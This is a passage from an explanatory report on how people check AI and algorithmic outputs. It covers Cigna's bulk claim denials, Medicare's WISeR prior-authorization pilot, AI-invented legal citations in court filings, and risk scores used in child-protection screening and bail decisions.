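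Penda had previously tried reminders based on fixed decision trees, which could not handle the variety of patients. An earlier language-model assistant helped somewhat, but Penda needed one that would step in at the right moments without tiring clinicians with alerts.

The study covered 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. Independent physicians who rated the visits found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had AI Consult. Patients' reports of how they felt afterwards did not differ significantly. The raters worked from written records, so fuller notes may account for part of the improvement.

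Like the screening results, these figures measure a whole workflow. A 16% reduction in diagnostic errors could mean that the software flagged few errors or that clinicians ignored many warnings. If the software flagged half of the errors, for example, clinicians would have had to correct about a third of those.

Having the software check the clinician's work has a clear advantage over having the clinician approve the software's drafts. The clinician forms a view before seeing the AI's, as the German radiologists did. If the software misses an error, the patient is no worse off than without the software, provided clinicians stay as careful and skilled as they were before. But this arrangement saves less work, since the clinician still does the whole job.

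### Cigna's bulk denials

In many US health plans, a doctor must confirm that a treatment was not medically necessary before the insurer refuses to pay. In March 2023, the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had been signing such refusals in bulk. A system called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis", picked out claims in which the treatment did not match an accepted diagnosis. Doctors could then reject them without opening the patients' files.

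Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, at an average of 1.2 seconds each, or about 100 hours in total. *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them*, in Becker's Payer Issues, quotes a former Cigna physician from the report: "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time."

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and said that the system speeds up payment for routine screenings by automatically approving correctly coded claims. InsuranceNewsNet's *Plaintiff drops out of lawsuit accusing Cigna of improperly rejecting claims* quotes the company as saying that PxDx "is not powered by AI or an algorithm". A simple comparison of codes may not count as AI, but the approval step has the same weakness whatever software comes before it.

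The timing is strong evidence that the doctors did not read the patients' files, since nobody can read one in 1.2 seconds. It is much weaker evidence that the denials were wrong, because many of the claims may have fallen outside the patients' cover. To find out whether the denials were correct, someone would have to check a random sample of them against the medical records and the terms of each plan.

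Patients sued in California and Connecticut. The *Third Amended Complaint* (2024) in the California case alleges that Cigna used PxDx to evade a legal duty to have a physician review each claim. NFP's *Court Allows Lawsuit Over AI Use in Benefit Denials to Proceed* (2025) reports that a federal judge let the case go ahead on 31 March 2025. The ruling did not decide whether any denial was wrong.

By August 2026 Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). The two sides proposed that the patients file their request to sue as a class by 29 October, with the last arguments on it due in March 2027. The court had earlier set the trial for 30 November 2027, more than five years after the denials.

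### What California requires of the reviewer

California's SB 1120, the Physicians Make Decisions Act, took effect in January 2025. It bars software from denying, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues involved, may make that decision. The reviewer must consider the treating clinician's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances.

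A doctor who rejects 50 claims in ten seconds without opening a file could not meet that standard, so the Act is stricter than a rule that requires only a doctor's signature. It also requires insurers to review the software's performance periodically and let regulators inspect it. But it sets no minimum time for a review and no limit on wrongful denials. A doctor could open every file, spend five minutes on it and still follow the software's suggestion every time. State insurance law also generally doesn't apply to Medicare or to employers that pay their workers' medical bills directly.

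Physicians can stop wrongful denials at this gate, but insurers can still let software approve requests by itself, so nobody has to look for wrongful approvals. Putting denials first is right for patients who need treatment, although an unnecessary operation can do harm as well as cost money.

### Medicare's WISeR programme

Medicare, the US government's health insurance mainly for people aged 65 and over, began a similar arrangement on 1 January 2026. Its WISeR pilot (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) covers six states and is due to run until the end of 2031. Private companies use AI to help judge whether Medicare should pay for treatments that the government considers prone to waste or fraud, such as steroid injections for back pain. Before the pilot, doctors in traditional Medicare rarely needed advance permission.

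CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026), from the agency that runs Medicare, sets out the process:

1. The doctor sends the company a request with the patient's records.
2. The company normally decides within three days, or two if delay could endanger the patient.
3. Before refusing on medical grounds, one of the company's clinicians must review the request and confirm that it fails Medicare's criteria.
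4. After a refusal, the doctor can resubmit as often as necessary and ask to speak to a clinician with expertise in the condition.

A doctor can also treat the patient first and have the company review the claim before Medicare pays it. Some requests never reach the clinician's review of medical need, because the company can dismiss them for an invalid patient number or missing billing details. These dismissals make sense administratively, but they still leave the patient without approval, so figures for clinician-reviewed refusals don't include every unsuccessful request.

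The companies earn a share of the money that refusals save, which gives them a reason to refuse. CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* lists several protections. A company gets nothing for a refusal that is later overturned, and only one payment per patient for a treatment, however many times the doctor resubmits. It can also lose its contract for poor performance. CMS audits decisions and cuts payments to companies with low quality scores.

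Records obtained through a lawsuit by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, show that low scores reduce payments by only 5% to 10%. If one wrongful refusal in five were overturned, a company with the full 10% penalty would still collect, on average, 72% of the usual payment for each wrongful refusal. The threat of losing the contract may matter more than the penalty. An independent reviewer with no stake in the savings would be a better safeguard than either.

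### Results from WISeR so far

In the first months, between January and March, CMS sent warning letters to four of the six companies, according to Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*. Genzeon, in New Jersey, had 459 cases awaiting a decision letter. Virtix Health, in Washington, had sent blank or incomplete letters, and CMS questioned its pattern of denials. According to EFF's records, two companies refused more than 20,000 requests in three months, and Virtix refused more than it approved.

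In Ohio, the company Innovaccer told CMS before the launch that its software was not ready and that it would approve every request automatically until it was. The rules allowed this because only refusals need a clinician.

Patients waited longer for treatment. Hanson cites a survey of 16 Washington hospitals published by Senator Maria Cantwell, who opposes the programme. In the survey, procedures that had taken about two weeks to complete were taking four to eight weeks just to be approved. The companies that replied to CMS mostly blamed the rushed start. Zyter, in Arizona, said its problems were technical and had not affected clinical review.

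In Texas, about 62% of requests were approved at first submission and 84% after further review, according to PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States*. If both figures cover the same requests, more than half of those refused at first were later approved. The first decisions may often have been wrong, or doctors may have left out documents and then supplied them. When only refused requests get further review, as with Doctronic's second opinions, the approval rate can rise but not fall.

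Appeals are also an imperfect guide. Office of Rep. DelBene (2026) cites a 2018 federal report in which 75% of appealed denials in private Medicare plans were overturned. This is worrying, but it doesn't give the error rate for all denials, because people are more likely to appeal when they have a strong case.

The best evidence so far is on how much treatment people received. Brown University's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026) describes a study that compared the six pilot states with the rest of the country, using health records up to June 2026. Patients there had 15% fewer steroid injections than expected and nearly 20% fewer of the other targeted treatments. The gap was widest in the first three months. Levin-Scherz (2026), in *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care*, adds that use of treatments outside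 the programme did not change significantly, which makes WISeR the likely cause. The records also included people who are not in Medicare, so the effect on Medicare patients may have been larger.

Hannah Neprash, who led the study, said it can't yet show whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. It also can't distinguish care that was refused from care that doctors never requested because of the paperwork. The company's clinicians don't review treatments that doctors have stopped requesting, even when patients need them.

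Virtix Health's *WISeR Model* (2026) says that CMS gave doctors with an average approval rate of at least 80% a one-year exemption from June. This rewards doctors for agreeing with the company, which is fair only if the company's decisions were right. CMS could check those decisions by having independent specialists judge a random sample of approvals and refusals from the full medical records. It could also publish how many of the software's proposed refusals the companies' clinicians rejected. If that number is close to zero, either the software is excellent or the clinicians are accepting its refusals with little scrutiny, and the specialists' findings would show which.

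## Checking AI-written work in law firms and courts

A lawyer who signs a court filing vouches for what it says, even if a junior colleague or a computer wrote it. Courts therefore relied on a form of case-by-case sign-off long before AI. Legal citations are easier to check than most medical advice, because anyone with a legal database can look up a case in minutes, and opposing lawyers have an incentive to do so. Large law firms have nevertheless missed invented cases, and some have appeared in judges' own rulings.

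### What a signature promises

In US federal civil cases, Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires lawyers to check what they file. By presenting a document to the court, a lawyer certifies that its legal arguments rest on existing law or on a serious argument for changing it, and that its factual claims have evidence behind them or probably will. The lawyer must first make "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances". The rule doesn't mention AI or explain how to check a citation, but a lawyer who never opened a cited case will struggle to show that the inquiry was reasonable. A judge can penalise a lawyer who breaks the rule and, ordinarily, the lawyer's firm too.

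People who represent themselves make the same promise when they sign a filing. They may have no legal training or subscription to a legal database, so their filings reach the court without expert review.

Formal Opinion 512, issued in 2024 by the American Bar Association (ABA), the largest US lawyers' organisation, explains how existing ethics rules apply to generative AI (GAI). *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) summarises it as requiring lawyers to know the technology's risks, verify its output and supervise its use. The amount of checking "will necessarily depend on the GAI tool and the specific task", according to a passage quoted by Vaquill, a company that sells legal data. This flexibility is sensible, since a list of possible witness questions needs less checking than a brief full of citations. But it leaves each firm to decide how much checking is enough. The ABA also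 tells managers to set clear policies on AI. Its opinion is advisory, and lawyers answer to the rules of their own state. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026) lists similar guidance from Texas, California, Michigan and North Carolina.

Lawyers in England have a professional duty not to mislead the court. In June 2025, the High Court applied this duty to the use of AI in *Ayinde v Haringey* and a second case heard with it. In the second case, a solicitor relied on research the client had done partly with AI, and 18 of the 45 cases cited did not exist. The court said lawyers who use AI for research must check the results against authoritative sources before relying on them. It also expected the heads of law firms and barristers' chambers to take practical steps, because guidance alone had not worked. Penalties include public criticism, referral to a regulator and, in the worst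 cases, contempt of court proceedings.

Problems have continued since that ruling. Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) reports that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism found at least 25 cases in 2026 affected by undisclosed AI use or other problems with AI tools. In a £16 million dispute between two Nigerian oil companies, a barrister's argument relied on a ruling that an AI had invented and attributed to a senior judge. In another case, a police officer gave Microsoft's Copilot an interview transcript and asked for a "tear-jerking" victim statement that would achieve the highest sentence. *76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations* (Lee, 2026), a separate list compiled by a barrister, covers confirmed and suspected false citations across the UK since the problem began.

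### From *Mata v. Avianca* to late 2026

The best-known early failure is *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger's injury claim against an airline. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* records that the passenger's lawyers filed a brief with at least six decisions that ChatGPT had invented, including false quotations. When the court and the airline's lawyers challenged the citations, the passenger's lawyers stood by them and supplied supposed copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written. In June 2023 the judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000 and ordered them to write to every judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion.

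Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, set up the database in 2025 to find out how common such cases were. It listed 2,334 by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). The entries are decisions in which a court or tribunal found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material, or content made up by an AI, along with some decisions in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed.

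People representing themselves accounted for 885 of the database's 1,492 US entries when Vaquill analysed it on 12 October, and lawyers accounted for 587. The number involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024 and 207 in 2025, and had reached 361 for 2026 by that date. Only 116 of the 587 were marked as leading to a professional sanction, since an entry may record just a warning.

The database leaves out false citations that nobody noticed, that lawyers removed before filing, or that never led to a written decision. Under Rule 11, an opponent who wants the court to penalise a lawyer must first give the lawyer 21 days to withdraw or correct the document, so some errors are removed without a ruling. Coverage is also better for the United States, where court records are easier to obtain.

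Recent figures suggest the problem may be shrinking. Robert reports 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin mostly credits better AI models and tools for the fall. But decisions come weeks or months after the filings they criticise, and the totals for recent quarters may grow as more decisions come to light. Subtler errors, which courts are less likely to notice, may also be replacing invented cases.

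Nobody knows how many errors lawyers caught before filing, so a catch rate can't be calculated from the database. Suppose the 587 US filings were the only faulty ones to get through. Lawyers would have stopped about half of the faulty drafts if there were 1,200, and 99% if there were 60,000. Charlotin told Robert that there are not that many cases, "all things considered". He may well be right, given how many documents lawyers file, but the total could be low because few drafts contained errors, even if lawyers checked them poorly.

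Lawyer Ex Machina's *How Do You Solve a Problem Like Hallucinations?* (2026) describes a proposal to make courts report AI-related sanctions to a central office. This would give a better count of the failures that courts punish. To learn what share of false citations its lawyers catch, a firm would have to keep its AI drafts and count the false citations they removed.

An audit in Canada shows how to measure citation errors in finished documents. *Organization's audit of Federal Court decisions finds dozens of inaccurate citations* (Mach, 2026) reports that the research company Courtready.ca examined nearly 2,500 Federal Court decisions. Its software compared the name of each cited case with the citation number beside it, and staff then read the mismatches. They found errors in 38 decisions, or about 1.5%. The company did not blame AI and described the court's accuracy as very high. People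 also get citations wrong, so a wrong citation number does not prove that AI wrote the document.

### How errors got through Sullivan & Cromwell

Sullivan & Cromwell, a leading US law firm that advises OpenAI, had the sort of safeguards a regulator might ask for. Above the Law's *Sullivan & Cromwell Files Emergency ‘Please Don’t Sanction Us For All These AI Hallucinations’ Letter* (2026) reports that the firm required two training modules on AI and tracked who completed them. Its manual told lawyers to "trust nothing and verify everything".

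On 9 April 2026 the firm filed an emergency motion in a New York bankruptcy court on behalf of the liquidators of Prince Global Holdings. Somebody had used AI while preparing it. The firm's AI policy called for checking the output against the original sources, but the firm later admitted that nobody had followed the policy. The firm's ordinary citation review, which applied whether or not a lawyer had used AI, then missed the AI's errors and others that seem to have been human mistakes.

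The opposing firm, Boies Schiller Flexner, found the errors in Sullivan & Cromwell's motion, according to Legal IT Insider's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises for hallucinated material in court filing*. Andrew Dietderich, a senior partner at Sullivan & Cromwell, learned of them on 16 April and wrote to the judge two days later. His letter listed about 40 corrections to the motion and related documents. The errors included wrong page and volume numbers, and quotations that did not appear in the cited cases.

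The first check, comparing the AI's output with the sources, was skipped. The failure of the second check is more troubling because the firm could carry it out without anyone admitting to having used AI. A reviewer who opened the cases and searched for the quotations would have found them missing. The reviewers may have looked mainly at the format of the citations, or assumed that the drafter had already read the cases. PYMNTS reports that the letter did not name the AI tool, so other firms cannot tell whether it was a general chatbot or a product made for lawyers.

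### How invented cases entered a murder ruling

A Georgia trial judge refused Hannah Payne a new trial in an order that cited invented cases. Payne is serving a life sentence plus 13 years for murder and other crimes. According to the Georgia Supreme Court's opinion in *Hannah Renee Payne v. The State* (Land, 2026), a prosecutor, Deborah Leslie, opposed Payne's request in a brief that cited nonexistent cases and real cases that did not support her argument. Leslie then prepared most of the order for the judge to issue, and the judge adopted much of it, including the false citations.

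When Payne appealed, Leslie again cited cases that did not support her argument. At a hearing on 18 March 2026, Chief Justice Nels Peterson told her that at least five of the cited cases did not exist and at least five more did not support the points she cited them for (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2026). Leslie later found 12 more errors, which she blamed on her use of AI, according to Court TV's *Payne appeal sent back to trial court as justices sanction prosecutor*.

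On 5 May the Supreme Court vacated the order and sent the case back to the trial judge. Bloomberg Law's *Georgia Prosecutor Punished for AI Errors in Murder Case Briefs* (2026) reports that the court also suspended Leslie from practising before it for six months.

Leslie apologised for failing to verify the citations independently. The trial judge should have provided a second check by reading the cases before adopting them as reasons for the ruling. US judges often save time by asking one side to draft an order, but a judge who edits a lawyer's draft is in much the same position as a doctor who edits a chatbot's reply, because the text already looks finished and plausible. The judge's signature also makes an error more dangerous, because later readers have good reason to trust a court's account of the law.

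Georgia's Court of Appeals had already vacated a divorce order that relied on non-existent cases, in *Shahid v. Esaam* in June 2025 (Watkins, 2025). *AI errors in murder case lead to discipline for Georgia prosecutor* (2026) reports that, after Payne's appeal, the state's Supreme Court urged trial judges to review proposed orders on the understanding that a lawyer may have used AI. This is good advice, but a judge should open the cited cases whoever wrote the draft.

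### How often legal research tools are wrong

Many legal products use retrieval-augmented generation, which means they search a legal database and write an answer from what they find. The standard test of these products is *Hallucination-Free?*, a Stanford study by Varun Magesh and colleagues of products on sale in 2024. It counted an answer as hallucinated if it stated the law wrongly or cited a source that did not support it. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) gives the products' hallucination rates as 17% to 33%. The general-purpose model GPT-4 hallucinated in 43% of answers. Searching a database reduced hallucinations, but the software can still retrieve the wrong case or misread the case it retrieves.

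beSpacific's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* (2026) describes a review in which Charlotin found that most of the main vendors had overstated how well they prevented hallucinations and later retreated, at least implicitly. Judges have noticed too. In April 2026 a federal appeals court dealt with a lawyer who had used CoCounsel, now sold by the owner of the Westlaw database, and warned that the risk remains even with tools from trusted providers.

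The products Stanford tested have changed since 2024, so their measured rates are out of date. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) provide newer figures in *Who Checks the Citations?*, but for ChatGPT rather than legal products. They gave 92 requests for legal documents to eight models that had each been the default in the free version of ChatGPT, then looked up more than 8,000 citations in the Westlaw and CourtListener databases. They counted a citation as false if the case did not exist or if the cited name and number belonged to different cases.

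| Model | False citations | Chance of at least one in a brief with 20 citations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (early versions) | about 25% | over 99% |
| GPT-4o (best version, mid-2024) | 1.23% | 22% |
| GPT-5.1 (late 2025) | 6.57% | 74% |

The figures in the last column hold only if errors are independent. They may instead cluster in a few bad drafts, which would leave more briefs without errors. But the test counted only the errors that are easiest to spot, so the true rate of unreliable citations was higher.

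Liu and colleagues conclude that newer models do not consistently hallucinate less, while Charlotin attributes the fall in cases during 2026 to better models. Both could be right, because the newest model Liu and colleagues tested was GPT-5.1, and stronger ones have come out since. A firm choosing a product now should test the current version on its own kind of work and count errors per citation as well as per answer, because one false citation among 20 in a brief could still bring a penalty.

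### Trials with law students

Randomised trials can show what happens when people use these tools and revise the output. In *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Jonathan Choi, Amy Monahan and Daniel Schwarcz had law students complete realistic legal tasks with or without GPT-4. The students worked much faster with GPT-4, but their work improved only slightly, and not on every task.

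Schwarcz and colleagues found larger benefits in *AI-Powered Lawyering* (2025). Upper-level law students completed six tasks with OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview, with the legal research tool Vincent AI, or with no AI. Both tools improved the quality of the work and raised productivity on five of the six tasks, by about 34% to 140% with o1-preview and 38% to 115% with Vincent AI.

The trial also found hallucinations in the students' finished work, including that of students who used o1-preview, whose analysis was otherwise deeper. Students who used Vincent, which retrieves real legal sources, produced about as many hallucinations as students with no AI. This gives firms a reason to prefer a tool that draws on a legal database, even if a general model reasons better.

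These results do not show how often students caught invented cases either, because a final document without any could mean that the student removed them or that the software never invented one. Students in a study also have no client, filing deadline or fear of a judge, so practising lawyers may behave differently. The models tested are old, so the productivity figures probably understate what current ones can do.

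### Errors a database can settle and errors that need judgement

A reviewer needs little legal skill to look up a citation but may need a great deal to decide whether the case supports an argument. The table groups common errors by the check that would find them.

| Error | What finds it | Legal judgement needed |
|---|---|---|
| The case does not exist | Searching for its name and number | None |
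| The name and number belong to different cases | Searching for both | None |
| The quotation is not in the case | Searching the text of the decision | None |
| The page reference is wrong | Opening the cited page | Little |
| Testimony or other evidence is invented | Reading the trial record | Little |
| A real case does not support the argument | Reading the decision | Often considerable |
| A case that hurts the argument is missing | Researching the question afresh | Considerable |

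The European Court of Human Rights found that one lawyer's work contained invented cases, invented paragraphs in genuine judgments, and real cases that contradicted the lawyer's argument (*Romanian lawyer barred for two years from representing applicants*, 2026). The court said that a quick look at its free online database would have exposed many of these errors. In November 2026 it barred the lawyer from representing anyone before it for two years.

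A search of case law will not reveal invented facts. The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal* reports that ChatGPT made up police testimony for an appeal. Every citation in such a brief could be correct, so the reviewer has to compare the factual claims with the trial transcript.

Inaccurate descriptions of cases are common, and a correction can leave them in place. Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, counted 2,203 matters in Charlotin's database and found that 933 involved a real authority cited for something it did not support. Brinsa (2026), in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, describes a Delaware dispute, *Leiske v. Kidd*, in which opponents complained of false quotations and invented legal claims. The lawyer admitted using AI to revise the brief and not checking the citations, and the next day filed a correction that removed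 the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate descriptions of the cases. The lawyer chaired the firm's AI subcommittee, and the firm had trained more than 200 employees. The court fined the lawyer $2,500 but did not penalize the firm.

Omissions are even harder to catch, as they are in medical notes. US ethics rules require lawyers to tell the court about binding decisions that directly contradict their case if the other side has not done so. A reviewer could confirm every citation in a brief and never learn that a higher court rejected the same argument last year.

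Software can take over some of this checking. Liu and colleagues planted errors in excerpts from briefs filed before 2022 and added AI-written case summaries, many of them false. GPT-5, given search tools, found 84.4% of the errors, including 95.2% of altered quotations and 83.2% of misdescribed cases. It found only 52.8% of wrong page references, partly because page numbers were hard to obtain from public sources.

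It also raised many false alarms. Its F1 score, which combines the share of errors found with the share of flags that were right, was 55.0%. Since it found 84.4% of the errors, only about 41% of its flags were right. About a quarter of the citations in the test contained errors. A typical filing has far fewer, so an even smaller share of flags would be right. Spending a few minutes checking a sound citation is much better than filing a false one, but a lawyer who keeps finding nothing wrong may start to ignore the warnings.

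AI also tends to offer an authority when none fits. Demir took 5,314 passages from US court opinions, each with the description of a cited case's ruling removed, and asked models to pick the right description from a list. For 1,670 passages, the list contained no right answer, and the models could choose "none". Six text-generating models still picked a description for 38% to 86% of these passages. A model named Jev, which gives a probability for each option instead of writing text, picked one for 30%, but it also wrongly chose "none" for 26% of the passages that did have a right answer.

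Most of these were recent but cheap models with little reasoning switched on, so the strongest current models may do better. The study also suggests using a second model to decide which citations need the most attention. Accepting the best text-generating model's answer only when a decision model agreed halved the number of wrong citations and left the disputed ones for a person to check. The two models can still agree on a wrong answer, so the other citations need checking too.

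### What courts and firms now require

Many courts have responded by asking lawyers to state in more detail what they already promise by signing a filing. Florida now requires filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and are cited accurately. Demir reports that Texas has proposed requiring a similar promise covering citations, quotations and rulings, and that California's state bar has proposed amending its ethics rules to include a duty to verify. California also requires its courts to adopt policies on their own use of generative AI. Individual US judges have issued more than 100 orders, ranging from bans on AI-written filings to requirements to disclose AI use.

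The federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi considered requiring lawyers to certify their use of AI but decided against it. Disclosure alone does little for accuracy, since a lawyer can truthfully disclose AI use and still file an invented case. Certifying that someone has opened each cited case is better because it specifies what must be checked, though a lawyer who signs a filing without reading it may sign the certification the same way.

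A stronger approach is to require lawyers to submit something that is hard to produce without checking their work. One proposal in Lawyer Ex Machina would require anyone who cites an unpublished case to attach a copy. But copies can be fabricated, as in *Mata v. Avianca*, where the lawyers submitted copies that ChatGPT had written. A link to the decision in an official database would be harder to fake and quicker for the court to check.

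Judges also use penalties to get firms or opponents to do the checking. Bloomberg Law's *Lawyer Who Misused AI Issued Non-Monetary Sanctions by Judge* (2026) reports that a judge in Maine ordered a lawyer to take a course and set up "clear procedures" at her firm. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that a New York judge ordered a lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered the false citations. This is fair to the lawyers who did the work and gives opponents a reason to check citations. But opponents are unreliable as a last check. Amir (2026), in *Judge kicks lawyers off cases are finding out both were using AI*, describes a case in which the lawyers on both sides had been using AI, and the judge removed them all.

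Courts tend to give lighter penalties to lawyers who admit errors quickly and fully. Vaquill describes two appeals courts that fined lawyers $2,500 each. One said greater openness would probably have reduced the penalty, and the other said it might have. In an Oregon case, lawyers deleted invented cases but kept the legal claims that relied on them. The judge called this a cover-up, and the penalties and fees reached about $110,000. A firm that finds an error should therefore tell the court and the other side at once, explain how it happened, and recheck the argument as well as the citation.

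Law firms usually rely on a written policy, training and a review of citations before filing. Above the Law recommends doing that review the old-fashioned way, with a junior lawyer printing out every case and checking the brief line by line, and a more senior lawyer then repeating the check. The second reader will add more by doing a different job. While the first confirms that every case, page and quotation is real, the second, who has not seen the AI's answer, can read the most important cases, write down what each decided, and search for contrary decisions.

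Properly checking a brief that cites 40 cases takes almost seven hours at ten minutes per case. Liu and colleagues found that newer models cite more cases per document than older ones, and less famous cases, which are harder to verify. In *Flow-by-Flow*, Naito (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that reviewers cannot keep up if the work grows by a steady percentage each year. At 30% a year, doubling a fixed staff would delay the overload by only 2.6 years. Courts cannot easily control how much people file, but a law firm can control its own filings, and its easiest safeguard may be to cite fewer cases and read all of them.

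There is little evidence that any of these measures works. Sullivan & Cromwell and the Delaware firm had policies and training before their errors, though these safeguards may also have caught many unreported ones. The number of US lawyers in Charlotin's database kept rising through years of well-publicised fines. Liu and colleagues cite judges who said that lighter penalties had failed to deter lawyers. The fall in cases during 2026 coincided with both stricter rules and better models, so the totals cannot show how much either contributed. To test a new rule, courts could check random samples of filings from before and after it, using the method Courtready.ca applied to Canadian decisions, and compare the results with those from courts that made no change.

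## Overruling risk scores in bail, child protection and welfare

Some American public agencies use software to analyze official records and estimate risks, such as the risk that a child will come to harm in the next year. An official then decides whether to follow the resulting score or recommendation. The official can't look up whether a forecast is right, as a lawyer can look up a citation, and may have good reasons to overrule even a correctly calculated score.

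### The software fault in Allegheny County

Call screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of suspected child neglect to investigate. In August 2016 they began using the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which uses records such as earlier reports about the family to produce a score from 1 to 20. The tool flags a case as a "mandatory screen-in" if it scores a child's risk of removal from home at 18 or more. Staff can still decline to investigate a flagged case if a supervisor agrees.

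The county later discovered that some database searches had wrongly returned zero, as if the family had no record of that kind, so staff had seen wrong scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, treated the fault as a natural experiment, a comparison that arises by accident rather than by design. Deliberately showing staff false scores about real children would have been unethical. The researchers recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones staff had seen between August 2016 and December 2017. Most of the errors were small.

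If staff had followed the scores blindly, they would have treated cases with the same displayed score alike. The table shows what they did when the displayed score was between 11 and 15.

| Displayed score | Cases staff chose to investigate | Investigated cases that led to services for the family |
|---|---|---|
| Too low | almost 60% | more than half |
| Correct or too high | about 30% | 15% |

The last column is a fairly independent check on the screeners' choices because the investigators who visit families don't see the score (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026, *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*).

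The evidence that staff resisted scores that were too high is weaker. Staff investigated 57% of cases with a wrong flag, compared with 66% of all flagged cases. Two years later, the same three researchers returned to the data in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2022) and counted only 41 cases with a wrong flag. The 95% confidence interval around the 57% therefore runs from about 42% to 72%, so the difference could be chance. After adjusting for the type of allegation and other factors, they found hints that a wrong flag made staff more likely to investigate, and that these investigations led to services less often, but neither result met their standard for statistical significance.

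The fault also probably affected mostly families with real records, rather than families at random, because a wrong zero can only replace a real record. Those families may have worried staff for other reasons, such as what the caller said. The study therefore shows that staff did not follow the score blindly, but it can't show that they recognised it as wrong.

Staff may have avoided some errors by giving the score little weight. They didn't ignore it altogether. After the tool was introduced, they investigated 71% of the cases that qualified for a flag, up from 58%. But outside the highest-risk cases, Fogliato and colleagues found no clear sign that decisions followed the score more closely than before.

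Caseworkers in Douglas County, Colorado, gave a similar tool even less weight. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, studied transcripts of meetings about 207 reports of suspected maltreatment, with the score available for a random subset. They found only two decisions that caseworkers changed because of a high score. Caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores but disregarded those in the middle. When they disagreed with a score, they said that the software relied too much on a family's history and didn't account for context.

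### Whether the Allegheny tool made decisions fairer

Before the tool, Allegheny staff investigated a larger share of reports about Black children than about white children, a gap of 10.9 percentage points. Rittenhouse and colleagues estimate that the tool cut this gap by 3.3 points. The tool also seems to have reduced errors. Cases in which staff declined to investigate and the child went into foster care within six months became 22% rarer for white children and 11% rarer for Black children. Unnecessary investigations also fell for both groups.

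Two of the three authors belonged to the team that built the tool, according to Allegheny County's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*. Fogliato and colleagues found that the gap hardly changed, although they used a shorter period and a different selection of cases. They also calculated that letting the software choose the highest-scoring cases by itself would have led to investigations of 66% of reports involving Black children and 51% of the others. That gap of 15 points compares with nine points for the staff who used the software.

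Rittenhouse and colleagues found that the gap shrank most among high-risk cases, where investigation was the default and declining to investigate required a supervisor's approval. A strong default can make decisions more consistent, but the 41 wrong flags suggest that it can also make an error harder to overrule. A county that uses such a default should regularly check a sample of flagged cases against the original records.

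### Bail recommendations in Wisconsin

In Dane County, Wisconsin, court commissioners decide whether an arrested person can go free on a signed promise to return or must post cash bail. The Public Safety Assessment uses the person's age and criminal history to score the risk of missing a hearing or committing a new crime. A formula then turns the scores into a recommendation.

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) reports the first year of a randomised trial of risk scores in bail decisions. A clerk gave the official the scores and recommendation if the case number ended in an even digit, and withheld them if it ended in an odd one. Of the 948 people whose scores were provided, 705 were released on a signature bond, as were 705 of the 943 whose scores were withheld. Providing the scores and recommendation therefore had little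 overall effect on the decisions.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) compared officials' decisions with the AI recommendations. Decisions differed from the recommendation in 30% of cases when officials couldn't see it and in 24.5% when they could. Seeing the recommendations thus shifted some decisions, but officials still overruled about a quarter of the recommendations, usually because they thought them too harsh.

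Whether those overrides were right is hard to measure, because when an official demands money from someone, nobody can observe what that person would have done if released on a signature. Random allocation should have made the two groups similar, so Ben-Michael and colleagues could estimate the difference between their error rates, although not the error rate of either group. Showing officials the recommendations did not change their error rate. Following every recommendation would have tended to produce more errors, especially by demanding money from people who would have stayed out of trouble without it, so the power to overrule was worth keeping.

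The final results, reported by Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024) in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, were similar. Officials moved modestly towards the recommendations. Among people with the second-highest score for new crime, 45% were released on a signature bond when officials saw the assessment and 58% when they did not. But 28% of people in the group with the assessment committed a new crime, compared with 27% in the other group. Missed hearings, days in jail and measures of racial fairness did not change significantly either.

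Griffin and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. The scores may have been poor at separating risky people from safe ones, and bail may rarely change what people do. They estimate that the type of bail affects the behaviour of only about 5% of those arrested. If so, even a perfect reviewer with a perfect score could prevent little crime through bail decisions. An agency should check that a decision can affect the outcome before paying for software and experts to improve the decision.

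### When judges overrule the wrong recommendations

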